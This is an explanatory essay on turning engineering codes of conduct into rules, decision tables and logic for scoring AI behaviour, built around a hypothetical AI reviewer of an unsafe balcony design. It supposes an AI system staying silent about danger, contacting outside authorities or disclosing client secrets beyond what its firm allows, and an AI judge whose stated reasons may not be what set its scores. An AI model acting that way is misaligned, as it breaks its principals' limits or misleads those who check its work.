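# Encoding Professional Norms as Rule-Based and Logic-Based Models to Measure AI Behaviour

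## What it means to hold an AI system to a profession's norms

Professional norms are the duties, prohibitions and permissions that a profession sets for its members, such as an engineer's duty to warn of danger or a lawyer's duty to keep a client's secrets. Encoding these norms means rewriting them as explicit rules or logical formulas that a computer can apply to the facts of a case. Language models now draft engineering reports and propose cancer treatments, and evaluators need a standard for judging whether a system did that work as a competent professional would have. Professions have long written such standards, but seldom in a form that a program can run.

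### Where professions set out what they expect

Minnesota State's textbook chapter *What is a profession?* lists four features that medicine, law, engineering and similar fields share: professionals meet a basic need through expert knowledge, only people with advanced training may do the work, the service cannot be fully standardised, and a distinctive moral code governs it. The moral code is hard to turn into rules because the work it governs cannot be fully standardised. No profession has a single rule book that settles every case, and the expectations are spread across several kinds of document that differ considerably in authority and precision.

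Codes of conduct are the most general. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, opens with six canons as broad as "avoid deceptive acts". It also includes rules as narrow as a ban on taking free designs from a supplier in return for specifying its product. The Code is not law. NSPE describes its ethics material as educational and refers complaints to the state licensing boards, whose own rules bind every engineer licensed in the state. In Britain, by contrast, the Engineering Council publishes five principles that underpin the codes of the separate engineering institutions, according to *Engineering council publishes updated Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026), a notice from the gas engineers' institution, IGEM.

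Technical standards are stricter about wording. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standards, tabulate the convention: "shall" marks a binding requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An encoder (the person or program that writes a norm in formal language) who treats every "should" as a "shall" turns recommendations into requirements. Codes also import whole standards by reference. NSPE's one-line rule that engineers approve only documents in conformity with "applicable standards" brings in a large body of other documents.

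Practice guidelines, which are most common in medicine, can already be close to algorithms. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* that the choice of regimen in oncology often depends on disease stage, molecular markers and earlier treatment, and that the guideline lays out the pathways. Guidelines are usually advisory, however, and a physician with a good reason may depart from one. A firm's operating procedures are often even more exact, down to who signs which form, but they apply only within the firm.

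Professional norms also include rulings. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, seven engineers who apply the Code to anonymous or hypothetical situations, has issued nearly 600 opinions. Each ruling is very precise about one set of facts, but the reader has to work out which other cases it applies to. Rulings can also go out of date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, and NSPE (2026), in a history of the Code, reports that the Board revoked two opinions on advertising in connection with a 1993 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. NSPE also removed the ban on competitive bidding from the Code itself after the Supreme Court ruled against the ban in 1978. A set of encoded norms therefore needs a date, as a statute does.

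### The overruled engineer and the balcony

Two of NSPE's rules make a good test case because one requires disclosure and the other restricts it. The version in force is from July 2019, the latest amendment NSPE lists. Under section II.1.a, when an engineer's "judgment is overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property", the engineer "shall notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate". Under section II.1.c, engineers "shall not reveal facts, data, or information" without the client's or employer's prior consent, except as "authorized or required by law or this Code". Section III.4 restates the duty of confidence for a client's business affairs and technical processes, extends it to former clients, and mentions no exception other than consent.

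Suppose a structural engineering firm uses an AI system to review designs. The system finds a balcony in the drawings for an apartment building whose supports will not carry the people likely to stand on it, and it issues a warning. The client, a developer, overrules the warning and wants the design to go ahead as drawn. The system can write to the firm's engineers and the client, and it can email anyone else, including the city's building department. The evaluator wants to judge what the system does next.

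A norm here means one professional expectation stated as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission that applies under given conditions. The engineer's duty to notify is an obligation, and the duty of confidence is a prohibition. A permission leaves the choice open, as when the Code allows engineers to voice technical opinions in public if they know the facts and the subject. North Dakota Courts' *Scope* (2006), an introduction to the state's conduct rules for lawyers, makes the same distinction. It uses "shall" and "shall not" to define proper conduct for purposes of discipline and "may" to mark an area of discretion, which a lawyer can decline to use without penalty. Although nobody can violate a permission, it belongs in the model because a permission to disclose can cancel a prohibition on disclosing.

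A norm's trigger is the condition under which it applies. Section II.1.a has a two-part trigger, which is met when someone has overruled the engineer's judgement and the circumstances endanger life or property. If the client had overruled a remark about the colour of the railing, the duty would not have arisen. An exception is a condition that switches off or changes a norm whose trigger is met. The closing words of section II.1.c are an exception, which is unusually awkward because an encoder has to search the rest of the Code and the law to find out what it covers.

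A decision model is a set of explicit rules or formulas that takes the facts of a case and returns a verdict on each norm: complied, violated, not applicable or undetermined. The case facts are statements about the situation and about what the AI system did. If the system says nothing more to anyone and goes on to the next drawing, it has violated the duty to notify. If the client had accepted the warning, the verdict on that duty would be not applicable. If the system writes a clear note to the firm's engineers and to nobody else, it has notified its employer, if the firm counts as one, but whether it also had to notify some "other authority" depends on what is "appropriate". That word is open-textured, meaning that its definition does not settle how it applies to new cases, and a model with no rule for it should return undetermined.

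The Board's opinions partly close the gap. In NSPE's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety* (1990), an engineer working for a building owner's attorney found structural defects that he believed to be an immediate threat to the tenants, and kept quiet because the attorney told him to. The Board held that he should have gone directly to the tenants and the public authorities. NSPE explains in the opinion that the exception in section II.1.c covers such a case, because the Code itself authorises disclosure where public safety is in danger. NSPE's *Public Welfare* concerns a homeowner who left an overloaded roof unrepaired after the engineer's warning. The Board wanted further action but saw no need to report to the authorities at once, since the threat did not appear imminent and possibly only the owner was at risk. It suggested a meeting with the owner's attorney and perhaps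 a second opinion. The balcony falls between these two cases, because tenants and their guests would stand on it but it has not been built yet.

An older NSPE opinion can suggest how to read today's Code, but it does not establish that reading, because the Board wrote it under canons that NSPE replaced in 1964. The opinion concerned a transit system that had failed its final tests. The Board told the engineer to exhaust every appeal inside the company before going to the client and the authorities, which would give the encoder a clear order of steps.

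A more basic difficulty is that the AI system is not an engineer. In a note to the Code, NSPE states that professional services "must be performed by real persons". The Board followed this in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, where an engineer had given AI-drafted plans only a cursory review and the client then found safety features missing. The Board faulted the engineer and held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. The *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), issued by the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, likewise leave the licence holder with complete responsibility however much the AI contributed. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) also puts the duty on people, but extends it to those who design, develop or oversee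 AI with a direct impact on public safety, asking that they meet the standards of engineering licensure.

So a verdict of "violated" against an AI system means, by analogy, that an engineer in the same position who did the same thing would have broken the norm. The evaluator has to choose how far the analogy extends. Treating the firm as the system's employer seems natural, but it is much less clear whether the system should ever write to the building department on its own. A firm could reasonably want it to alert only the engineer in charge, because that engineer holds the duty. The evaluator has to settle this before scoring, since the same conduct may pass on one reading and fail on the other.

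### Steering a system and judging one

People can use a decision model to steer a system while it acts or to judge afterwards what it did. MedDEx, the framework that Lu and colleagues built for treatment planning, is an example of steering. A language model reads the clinical record and fills in a structured description of the patient. A program then applies the guideline's rules to find the permitted treatments, and the language model writes a recommendation within that set. Because the middle step uses no language model, identical inputs to it always follow the same path through the rules, which a reader can inspect.

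An evaluator using those same rules to judge the system would take its trace (the time-ordered record of what it said and did), extract the case facts and run the rules over them, without intervening in the system's behaviour. A wrong rule in a steering model produces a wrong treatment, whereas in a judging model it produces a false accusation or a missed fault. The evaluator can also accept "undetermined" as a result and send the case to a human, an option that a steering model lacks because the clinician is waiting for an answer.

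Most early work aimed to steer or advise. In medicine, Arden Syntax, which grew out of a 1989 meeting in New York State, stores each clinical decision as a separate module that can raise an alert when a patient's data meet its condition. PROforma, which researchers at a London cancer charity developed in the 1990s, represents a whole guideline as a network of tasks. In law, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a large part of the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986. The program used facts about a person's birth and parents to determine whether that person was a citizen. This is closer to judging, since the program draws a legal conclusion from facts.

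Machine ethics, the attempt to give machines moral standards of their own, has mostly focused on steering. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 49 papers describing 48 systems and reports that the field's emphasis is on designing machines that could act ethically by themselves. It repeats the philosopher James Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents, which have normative premises in their programming or reasoning, and implicit ones, such as autopilots, which are merely built to be safe. A steering model turns a system into something like an explicit agent, but judging a system does not require it to be one. An evaluator can check whether the balcony reviewer's conduct conformed to NSPE's Code even if the reviewer contains no trace of the Code.

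### Four ways to score the same conduct

A formal model is only one way to mark the balcony case, and for some purposes it is the wrong one. An answer key takes the least work. The evaluator writes questions with one right option each and counts the correct answers. MedGUIDE, which Lu and colleagues used, is a set of multiple-choice questions of this kind, built from guideline decision trees. Anyone can check the marking. But conduct over several hours can't be reduced to one right option. The system might write to the project engineer, wait, and then write to the client, or do it the other way round, and both may be fine. A question about whom to notify would show whether the system knows the rule, but not whether it acts on the rule while an impatient client is asking for the drawings.

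A rubric is a list of criteria with marks attached, and experts award the marks after reading the trace. An experienced structural engineer can tell whether the warning was clear enough for a developer to understand, but it would be hard to write a formal rule for that. The marks are hard to check, however. If one engineer gives four points out of five for "notified the appropriate authority" and another gives one, the marks alone don't show whether they disagree about what happened or about what the Code requires. Experts are also expensive, so they can mark only a small number of traces.

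A language model can judge any number of traces against the norm, and it can read free text. But it is hard to establish that the model applied the norm as written, because the explanation it prints may not be what determined the mark. It may also give the same trace a different mark on another run. Lu and colleagues repeated their model-based evaluations five times and hid from the judge which method had produced each answer, precautions that are unnecessary when marking against an answer key.

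A formal decision model lets the evaluator identify the norm, condition and fact that produced a verdict, and alter one fact to see whether the verdict changes. Engineers who dispute the result can find the line they disagree on. However, the encoding may misstate the norm, and it leaves out anything nobody thought to include. Somebody also has to extract the facts from the trace, which can introduce errors.

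Lu and colleagues' results bear on both the strength and the weakness, although they come from a steering system and from models of about eight billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. On the MEGA-CDP benchmark, with Qwen3-8B, executing the guideline with rules gave 96.3% agreement with the reference conclusions, compared with 83.7% for the best arrangement in which the language model executed it. A language-model judge has to execute norms in much the same way, so it can make the same kind of mistake, though a stronger model would presumably make fewer. On MedGUIDE the advantage of rules shrank to under half a point, because the guideline often left several options open and the rules could not choose among them. Rules also cannot correct a language model's misreading of a record. In lung cancer staging, where rules computed the stage from evidence that the language model had extracted,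 the result was exactly right in only 18% to 32% of cases.

Engineers have their own objection to encoding professional norms in formal models. In the case of the overloaded roof, the Board wrote that "no rule or set of rules can apply without a careful evaluation" of all the issues involved. Taken literally, this rules out a model that determines from a trace whether the system behaved ethically, but it allows a more limited one. In the balcony case, a formal model can show that the client overruled the warning, that lives were at stake if the facts were entered correctly, and that the system wrote to one address and not to another. An engineer has to judge whether the building department was an appropriate authority, because that question requires careful evaluation. Without that judgment, the verdict stays undetermined.

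## Turning professional documents into a list of testable norms

Much of NSPE's Code, such as its provisions on commissions, advertising and luring engineers from other employers, has no bearing on a system that reviews drawings. An encoder who turned every line into a rule would have a long list of rules that hardly ever applied. Listing norms is mostly selecting and rewording, and the encoder's choices at this stage determine many verdicts before anyone writes a formula.

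### From the document to the norm record

The encoder starts with the role and the setting, because each norm binds a particular party. In the balcony case, the system works under an engineer who is responsible for the project, and it does not sign or seal anything. If the same system worked for the city's building department, the developer would not be its client, and its duties of confidence would be quite different.

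The next step is to list the relevant documents and rank them by authority. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) lists the documents for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. It starts with global ethics frameworks from UNESCO and the OECD, followed by international standards, European Union law and national guidance for the care sector. This order runs roughly from general to specific, but it does not rank authority, because the EU laws are binding and the UNESCO recommendation is not. An encoder who expects documents to conflict needs a ranking by authority. In the balcony case, statute and the state licensing rules would come first, then the Code, then the Board's opinions as interpretations of the Code, and finally the firm's own procedures, which can add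 duties but cannot excuse a breach of anything ranked above them.

The choice of document can change the verdict. NCEES's *U.S. Codes of Ethics* (2019), a handout from the council of US licensing boards, sets the engineering societies' codes side by side. One code requires engineers "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". Under that wording, the balcony reviewer's duty would begin when it found the weak supports, before the client had overruled anything. The International Society of Automation's code has nearly the same duty to notify as NSPE's, but the duty arises "where such obligations are abused". The encoder would have to decide whether a developer's refusal is an abuse.

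The encoder then splits the text into single norms, each with its own verdict. Section II.1.a of NSPE's Code contains two duties, to notify the employer or client and to notify any other appropriate authority. A system can comply with one and violate the other, which a combined norm would hide. Opinions also need careful reading, because the discussion and the conclusion can conflict. In its opinion on AI-drafted plans, NSPE's Board writes in the discussion that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure under section III.9, but concludes that the engineer had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose it unless the contract required it. An encoder who relied on the discussion would record an obligation where the conclusion supports at most a recommendation. The conclusion is the safer source because it is the Board's answer to the question.

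Each norm then gets a record. In *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, Roshankish and Fornara build this record from three classes of event: the one that activates the norm, the action it regulates, and one that limits when the action counts. In their example of Milan's traffic charge, a driver who enters the restricted zone between 7:30 and 19:30 has to pay five euros before midnight. Entering is the trigger, paying is the required act, and midnight is the deadline. Paying before midnight fulfils the obligation, and reaching midnight without paying violates it. For a prohibition, the outcomes are reversed. Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its distribution, so a loan within that time is a violation, and two years without a loan is compliance.

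The entry for each professional norm must also include its bearer (the person or system it binds), its exceptions and the passage it came from. Source documents omit the deadline more often than any other entry. Section II.1.a, for example, requires notification but sets no deadline. Without one, an evaluator could not show that the system had failed to notify anyone, because it might still do so later. The encoder has to supply a deadline and mark it as an addition.

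Some provisions can't become testable norms. NSPE's Code recommends but doesn't require that engineers follow the principles of sustainable development, saying only that they "are encouraged to" do so. It also tells them to be guided by the highest standards of honesty and integrity, but doesn't specify which actions would meet this standard. Section III.1.b is a harder case because it requires engineers to advise a client when they believe that a project will not succeed, and nobody can read an AI system's beliefs from its trace. The encoder can replace the belief with something observable, such as a statement in the system's working notes that the project will fail, but the norm would then not apply to a system that wrote no notes. Provisions that remain untestable should stay in the list with the reason they can't be tested. Otherwise, a system might get full marks on a code only because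 the encoder had removed the demanding parts.

### Principles, capabilities and proxies

Codes often state a principle without specifying the conduct it requires. The best-known line in engineering ethics, "Hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", does not specify what a drawing reviewer should do. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for turning principles into what it calls SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). Professional codes are one of the ten sources it lists for these rules, along with others such as statutes, religious customs and members of the public.

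One example is a robot that helps a person at home to get dressed. Its developers list its capabilities: recognising speech, speaking, estimating the user's posture, reading a smart watch, calling a support team, and opening and closing the curtains. Stakeholders, including users, carers and lawyers, choose the principles that matter in that setting, such as autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. For each principle they look for a proxy, something the robot can observe or do that stands in for the principle. The robot can't measure autonomy directly, but it can ask for assent and register the answer, so assent becomes a proxy for autonomy. The group then links proxies to capabilities and writes a rule for each link.

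The rules start simple and acquire exceptions. The robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to, which respects the user's autonomy. But the user may be undressed, so the group adds an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Refusing may upset the user badly, so the group adds an exception to that exception, under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. Each addition can raise a new concern, and the group then repeats the process. In later work on a care robot that gives medication, *Normative conflict resolution* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) adds urgency as a condition, so the right action depends on both how soon the patient needs the drug and whether the patient agrees to take it.

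A proxy fails when it doesn't match the principle it stands for. One of ALMI's draft rules required the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person did not assent. Calinescu and colleagues ran a logical check on the rules and found that the robot would never call for someone unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot assent. They changed the exception to cover only people who respond but withhold assent, which meant the robot needed a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting a reply. The encoder can look for similar mistakes by asking, for each proxy, when it would be absent even though the principle still mattered.

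The method has limits as a source of professional norms. Townsend and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, and it yields only what the participating stakeholders agree on. That is reasonable for a dressing robot, which has no profession to set its duties. An engineer's profession has already set the engineer's duties, and a group of stakeholders has no authority to amend them. An encoder can still use the method's idea of a proxy. In the balcony case, "notify" needs a proxy. Sending an email is too weak a test, because the system could send it to a mailbox that nobody reads, or mention the supports only on page 40 of a routine report. A better proxy is a message to a named person that identifies the balcony and states that the supports will not carry the expected load and that people could be hurt.

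### Duties that only a licensed person can perform

The Code is written for licensed human engineers. It requires them to sign and seal plans, undertake only work for which education or experience qualifies them, and withdraw from a project when a client insists on plans that break the applicable standards. An AI system that reviews drawings has no seal and no commission to give up. If the encoder copied these duties unchanged, the resulting rules would either count the system as in violation for failing to do something impossible or never apply because their conditions would never be met.

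For each norm, the encoder therefore needs to know whether the system can perform the act and whether the profession reserves that act for a licence holder. A prohibition on revealing the client's data applies to the system unchanged, because a system with email can reveal them. The duty to approve only conforming documents stays with the engineer. NSPE requires the engineer in "responsible charge" to take an active part from conception to completion, and does not accept reviewing the drawings afterwards as a substitute. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) likewise leaves the final decision with engineers. The Board compares using AI to directing an intern, whose recommendations the engineer should challenge and understand before accepting them. The encoder can use the same comparison to restate an engineer's duties for the system. An intern who finds a dangerous balcony does not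 decide whether to seal the drawings, but has to tell the engineer in charge.

A duty that falls on the supervising professional may still imply a norm for the AI system. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors requires licence holders who use AI to keep detailed records, including calculations and data inputs and outputs, to demonstrate responsible charge. An engineer can hardly keep those records if the system discards its calculations. An encoder could derive a norm that the system must preserve its calculations, but should label it as derived because no regulator has addressed it to a machine.

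Evaluators need to be cautious when a system lacks the means to perform a duty, because a developer could remove the duty by removing the channel the system would use to perform it. For example, a reviewer without email access does not violate a duty to send an email. Calinescu and colleagues treat such a gap as a design fault. In their view, a robot that can tell when a patient is unwell should also have some way of calling for help. If the gap can't be closed, they consider cancelling the project a proper outcome. An evaluator can follow them by marking the duty "not applicable" for the system and reporting separately that the firm deployed a reviewer with no means of raising an alarm.

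### Words that the text leaves open

Even a well-split norm with the right bearer may contain a word like "appropriate". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why better drafting cannot remove all such words. A rule has to use general terms, and a general term has plain cases and doubtful ones. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a bus is plainly a vehicle. A child's electric toy car has only some features of the plain cases, and the word alone is not enough to decide whether the ban covers it. Hart argued that rule-makers cannot settle every such case in advance because they cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park but had never weighed quiet against children playing with toy cars, so the official who decides the case has to make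 that choice.

Hart thought rules settle most cases, because most cases are plain. He also thought it a mistake to try to settle every question in advance, because that means deciding blindly about cases nobody has seen. The phrase "such other authority as may be appropriate" fits his account. It plainly covers a building department with power to stop the work when the danger is grave and close, but whether it covers the developer's insurer or bank is doubtful.

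An encoder has four ways of handling an open-textured term, and the one that takes the least effort is a fixed threshold. "Endanger life" could mean that the supports carry less than the load the building code prescribes. Anyone can check the result, and two evaluators will agree. But the threshold may not match what the profession means by the term. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (LN2FR 2022), Westhofen and colleagues, who formalised part of Germany's road traffic law for automated cars, use the term "congruence problem" for the question of whether the system's reading of a rule matches the legal one. A threshold is easiest to defend when somebody with authority set it, as a building code does for loads. If the encoder alone decides that "promptly" means within 24 hours, a system that writes after 25 hours may fail the test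 without breaking the profession's rule.

A list of factors is closer to how tribunals reason. Researchers in AI and law have long represented trade-secret disputes this way, in programs such as HYPO and CATO. Each factor favours one side, as when security measures help the owner of the secret or disclosure in a public forum helps the defendant. In the balcony example, the Board's opinions suggest factors such as how imminent the danger is and whether anyone besides the client would be exposed to it. But a list does not assign a weight to each factor, so cases with factors on both sides remain unresolved unless earlier decisions show how to resolve them.

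Someone also has to identify the factors in each case. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh tested whether language models can do this, in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (NLL2FR 2025). They took eight factors each from trade-secret law and credit-card applications and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite write 254 short cases per domain, one for nearly every combination. They then asked the models which factors each case contained. The models did well on concrete factors and badly on ones that depended on context, which are the ones people encoding norms most want help with. Both models are now old, and real records are messier than model-written cases, so current models could do better or worse on real records than these results suggest.

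The third option is a graded, or fuzzy, value. In fuzzy logic a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, so a person can be 0.6 distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies this to the curtain rule. Each garment has a value, and the robot counts the user as dressed if the total reaches 0.8. A sock at 0.12 and a hat at 0.11 make 0.23, so a user wearing only those counts as undressed.

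"Highly distressed" takes more work. The robot reads the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and works out how far each reading belongs to levels such as low, medium and high. A table of rules assigns a distress level to every combination, with low counting as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. Each rule gets a weight *w*, which is the smallest of its four degrees of membership, and the distress score is the weighted average of the rules' outputs *D*:

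score = (D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Four inputs with three levels each give 81 combinations. Assadi and Inverardi arrive at up to 243 rules because they also count the three possible outputs. In their example, the score of 0.635 is above the cut-off they set at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

This method lets several borderline readings add up, where a single threshold would ignore them all. But it still ends in a threshold, and it adds dozens of other chosen numbers before that point. Assadi and Inverardi don't show how they calculated the score of 0.635. If only the medium and high rules contributed, their formula would give that score with 55% of the weight on medium, yet the robot would still treat the user as highly distressed. The inputs are also questionable. For a 40-year-old, heart rate is medium from 90 to 153 and fully high only above 180. Those figures match a common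 exercise formula (220 minus age, with a target zone of 50% to 85%), so the scale may reflect exertion rather than distress. A term like "appropriate authority" would be even harder to encode this way, because no engineering body has ever issued numbers to start from.

The remaining option is to enter an expert's finding as a fact. The model contains the condition "an engineer has found that the building department was an appropriate authority", engineers read the trace and answer yes or no, and the model applies its rules to the answer. Courts treat "reasonable care" similarly. This leaves the decision with people the profession would trust to make it, and if two engineers disagree, the evaluator can see exactly where. However, it is slow and expensive, and engineers who know that a balcony later collapsed will probably judge the system's silence more harshly than they would have at the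 time, so they should see only the information the system had.

A sensible encoder will combine these methods for most professional norms. Thresholds are appropriate where a standard already supplies one. Where the profession deliberately left a term to judgement, an expert should decide whether it applies, using a list of factors to keep different experts' answers comparable. Graded values seem hard to justify for deciding whether someone violated a particular norm, because the person accused cannot check where the numbers came from.

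### The objection from professional judgement

A critic may object that all this makes only minor improvements, because being a good engineer or doctor was never a matter of rules. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that nobody can produce a set of rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Moral particularists go further and hold that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, so even a long list of exceptions misdescribes how reasons work. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that beginners follow rules while experts recognise a situation and respond to it, so a rule book describes only how beginners work.

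The Dreyfuses' argument is the easiest to answer, because a decision model used for judging does not have to reproduce how an expert decides. A disciplinary tribunal likewise needs no theory of how engineers think. NSPE's Board judges conduct after the event by citing provisions and applying them. In its opinion on AI-drafted plans, the Board lists nine provisions and explains what was wrong with each use of the AI tool. Professions that publish such rulings have already accepted that outsiders can state which requirement a member broke.

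Turing's point is harder to address, because an unfinished list of exceptions produces false accusations. A system may have had a good reason for its silence that no encoder thought of. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could finish the list. Townsend and colleagues cite John Horty, who doubts that anyone can formulate a fully qualified rule, and Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who think a principle can cover its own exceptions by referring to them collectively. In practice, the encoder borrows a little from both views by adding a final condition to each norm, that nothing else in the case excuses the conduct. An engineer decides whether that condition holds whenever the model is about to return "violated", which takes little work if violations are rare. The encoder adds any new excuse to the list and stops, as Townsend and colleagues suggest, when further rounds no longer add confidence.

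This also tests the particularists' objection. If reviewers keep finding new excuses for breaches of a norm, round after round, the particularists are right about that norm and it should come off the list. They are wrong about it if reviewers stop finding new excuses, which will probably happen quickly for confidentiality and may never happen for "act as faithful agents". The objection does succeed against using these models to judge a system's overall conduct. A system that breaks no norm on the list may still have written a clumsy warning, at a bad moment, to a client who needed careful handling.

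### The norms for the balcony

The procedure gives five records for the balcony case. Two come from Section II.1.a, whose wording shows why norms need restating. Read literally, "employer or client" would let the system comply by repeating its warning to the developer who has just rejected it. For a system in an intern's position, the encoder replaces the phrase with "the engineer in charge". The example assumes that the firm has permitted the system to write to the building department, so the duty to notify an outside authority stays with the system. If the firm had forbidden this, the duty would pass to the engineer.

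| Norm | Bearer | Trigger | Act | Exceptions | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | AI system | Client overrules its warning; life or property in danger | Must notify the engineer in charge | None stated | Before it starts another drawing (encoder's addition) | II.1.a, restated |
| N2 | AI system | As N1, and engineers find that an outside authority is appropriate | Must notify that authority | None stated | As N1 | II.1.a |
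| N3 | AI system | It holds facts, data or information from the work | Must not reveal them without prior consent | The law or the Code authorises or requires it | None; always in force | II.1.c |
| N4 | AI system | It holds confidential information on the client's business or technical processes | Must not disclose it without consent | None in the text | None; always in force | III.4 |
| N5 | Engineer in charge | Plans break applicable engineering standards; client insists on them | Must notify the proper authorities and withdraw | None stated | None stated | III.2.b |

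The building code's load requirements set the threshold for danger in N1 and N2, while an engineer must judge what is "appropriate". N5 doesn't count towards the system's score, but it affects what the engineer needs to know. If the supports break an applicable standard, section III.2.b requires the engineer to notify "the proper authorities", without the qualification "as may be appropriate". A note that mentions the danger but not the breach therefore omits something the engineer has to act on.

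A message to the building department about the supports might well disclose the client's technical processes, so N2 could require what N4 forbids. A later NSPE opinion recalls a similar conflict in Case 89-7, in which an engineer kept quiet about safety violations because of the terms of an agreement with the client. The Board found the silence unethical and described the case as a conflict between loyalty to the client and public safety. The encoder should cite that ruling beside N4 but limit the exceptions column to what the Code states, because adding an exception at this stage would hide the conflict from anyone who later wanted to check how the model resolves it.

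## Writing norms as decision tables, trees and logic programs

Norm N1, the duty to tell the engineer in charge when a client has overruled a warning about danger, depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether the client overruled the warning, whether life or property is in danger, and whether the system notified the engineer in charge before it started another drawing. A decision table gives a verdict for each of the eight possible sets of answers. A decision tree asks the same questions in a fixed order, and a logic program states the norm as if-then rules that a computer can chain together. All three can return identical verdicts on N1, but they differ in how easily an encoder can spot a mistake and in how fast they grow as a norm becomes more complicated.

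### Decision tables

| Client overruled the warning | Life or property in danger | Engineer in charge notified in time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Complied |
| Yes | Yes | No | Violated |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Yes | No | No | Not applicable |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| No | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| No | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| No | No | No | Not applicable |

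OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2023), a standard from the industry consortium Object Management Group, sets out how to write and read such tables. Each row is a rule, and it matches a case when every condition in the row holds. A dash marks a condition that makes no difference, which lets the encoder shorten the table to four rows:

| Overruled | Danger | Notified | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
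| Yes | Yes | Yes | Complied |
| Yes | Yes | No | Violated |
| Yes | No | – | Not applicable |
| No | – | – | Not applicable |

A row with one dash stands for two of the original rows, and a row with two dashes stands for four. The short table therefore covers all 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 sets of answers.

Suppose the encoder had left out the row for a client who overrules a harmless remark, such as the one about the colour of the railing. The other three rows cover only six of the eight possible sets of answers. A program can find the gap without any engineering knowledge by generating all eight sets and printing those that match no row, here yes-no-yes and yes-no-no.

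The program finds contradictions by comparing rows. An encoder following the code reprinted by NCEES, under which the duty begins before anyone overrules the warning, might add the row "–, yes, no: violated". The program compares the new row with each of the others. Two rows overlap if their entries are compatible in every column. The new row overlaps "no, –, –: not applicable", because both match a case in which the client accepted the warning, people were in danger and the system told nobody. The verdicts differ, so the program reports the pair, and the encoder has to decide which code the model follows. The new row also overlaps "yes, yes, no", but both return "violated", so they don't contradict each other.

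OMG's standard requires each table to have a "hit policy", which determines what happens when several rows match. Under Unique, the default, rows may not overlap. Under Any, they may overlap if their outputs agree. Priority returns the matching output that ranks highest in a list the encoder wrote beforehand, First returns the output of the topmost matching row, and Collect returns the outputs of all matching rows. OMG does not consider First good practice, because the table's meaning then depends on the order of its rows and people find it hard to check. In one of the standard's examples, a retailer outside the United States who orders online gets no discount, because the row for foreign customers is above the row that gives retailers 5%. Swapping the two rows would give the same retailer the 5% discount.

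Unique and Any are the better policies for judging conduct. Priority or First would resolve the contradiction between the two engineering codes without reporting it, and the system might be marked as breaching a rule that NSPE never wrote. Collect is useful in a separate table that lists every provision a case breaches.

Listing every set of answers stops working once a condition contains a number. OMG warns that the ranges "<5" and ">5" leave out 5 itself, and an encoder could easily make the same mistake with supports that carry exactly the prescribed load. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, solve this by treating each row as a box in a space with one dimension per column. Rows overlap where their boxes intersect, and any region outside all the boxes is a missing rule. For a table with rules r₁ to rₚ, the two requirements are:

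- Complete: for every possible input x, at least one of r₁, …, rₚ matches x.
- Unique: for every possible input x, at most one of r₁, …, rₚ matches x.

Their algorithms sweep along one column, keep a list of the boxes open at each point, and repeat the search in the next column for those boxes only. To test them, Calvanese and colleagues built tables of about 500 to 1,500 rows from loan data and deliberately damaged a tenth of the rows. The slowest check took 31 seconds on one laptop core, and few encoded codes of conduct will have tables that large. In practice, how a tool reports overlaps matters more than its speed. For one table of 998 rows, their method listed 447 groups of overlapping rows, while a reconstruction of a commercial editor's method repeatedly reported the same overlaps and listed 10,920.

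These checks can't show whether a table has the right columns. In one NSPE case, an engineer at a state university specified emergency exit lights that the building code required, and an administrator with no technical background insisted on deleting them to save money. The engineer objected strongly. Because the administrator works for the employer, a column headed "employer notified" would get a yes. But the Board expected the engineer to go above both his manager and the administrator, so the column should have recorded whether he told someone with authority over the people who overruled him.

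Some questions cannot be reduced to a heading. In another NSPE case, an engineer spoke to a town supervisor, who agreed to look into the matter, but nothing happened. The answer under "Notified" is clearly yes, but the Board was asking how far the engineer's duty extends after notification, and it wrote that there is "no black and white standard" for such cases. To answer that question, an evaluator needs an engineer's finding as an input, as with "appropriate" in N2.

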